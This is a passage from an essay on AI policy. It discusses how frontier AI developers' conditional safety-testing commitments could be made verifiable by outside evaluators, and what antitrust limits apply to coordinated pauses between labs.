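Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raised a different objection, that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or could see when pre-training began. It conceded that the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

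The evaluators could in principle check both the delay and the 14-day wait. But thezvi wrote in December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the laboratories had promised evaluators full employee-like access and were not providing it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### Making a condition testable

A conditional commitment is of little use if only the company that made it can tell whether the condition holds. The developer with two-month tests could write an escape clause that others can check. It would promise full tests for every model above a stated capability level. If a named outside evaluator confirmed that a rival had released such a model after less than a month of testing, the developer would publish the finding and give the rival 30 days to answer. It could then shorten its own tests by two weeks, without dropping any that guard against severe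 harm to outsiders. It would restore the full two months as soon as the evaluator confirmed that the rival had resumed proper testing.

The trigger in this clause is an event defined by a number. Anthropic's appendix instead relies on phrases such as "significant lead", and the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. But a number is not enough by itself, because a testable clause must also state which models it covers. Gallagher describes a framework in which xAI, Musk's AI company, said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released one that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

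OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, as a metric all developers could use for such triggers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so nobody else can verify them.

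Verification depends as much on what the evaluator has to check as on who the evaluator is. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. Countries could count missiles by satellite, but a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering questions. An evaluator inside the company can more easily confirm that a test took place, or that a training run began on a certain date, than measure how fast AI is improving itself.

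The evaluator must also be independent. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, but Anthropic chooses the reviewers. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until companies settle on and publish their measures, independent auditing will remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

The 30 days' notice gives the rival a chance to correct a mistaken finding and gives legislators and customers time to object. The limit on the developer's response reduces the harm if the finding is wrong anyway, since the public loses two weeks of testing instead of two months. The limit also reduces the damage if other rivals copy the response. Without a way back to full testing, a single lapse could end the restraint permanently, as it does under grim trigger.

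### Antitrust limits

If developers set such terms together, they may violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists an agreement to pause development when a model breaches a safety threshold as one possible form of cooperation. A competition authority may see a joint pause as an agreement between rivals to restrict output, which can leave customers with fewer products and higher prices. Sharing test results could also reveal commercially sensitive plans.

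The law does not necessarily forbid every such agreement, but Felstead argues that the possibility of a legal case may deter companies from useful cooperation. He suggests that Congress could adapt existing laws on information sharing and joint research, or that regulators could publish guidance on what they will allow. Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024.

Amodei's September plan included an antitrust waiver. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". His concern is reasonable, because companies that agree on how fast to develop could use the agreement to hold back smaller competitors. A narrower exemption could cover only safety tests, incidents and limits that a public authority had approved, and exclude prices and customers. An evaluator could also tell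 each company whether its rivals were within the agreed limit, without revealing their plans.

Altman is right that companies need not wait for an exemption to act alone. A developer can admit evaluators, run longer tests or delay its own training without an agreement with its rivals. It may need an exemption to agree with them on a starting date or a speed limit. Even a public offer to slow down "if you will" could raise legal questions if a rival accepted it.

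The two companies' November proposals differ on this point. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's relies on standards agreed between laboratories, gives governments no specific role, and leaves open who would verify compliance and what would follow a breach. Amodei asked for legislation that would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block a model's training or release. A law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 days would bind them all from the same date, without any agreement between them.
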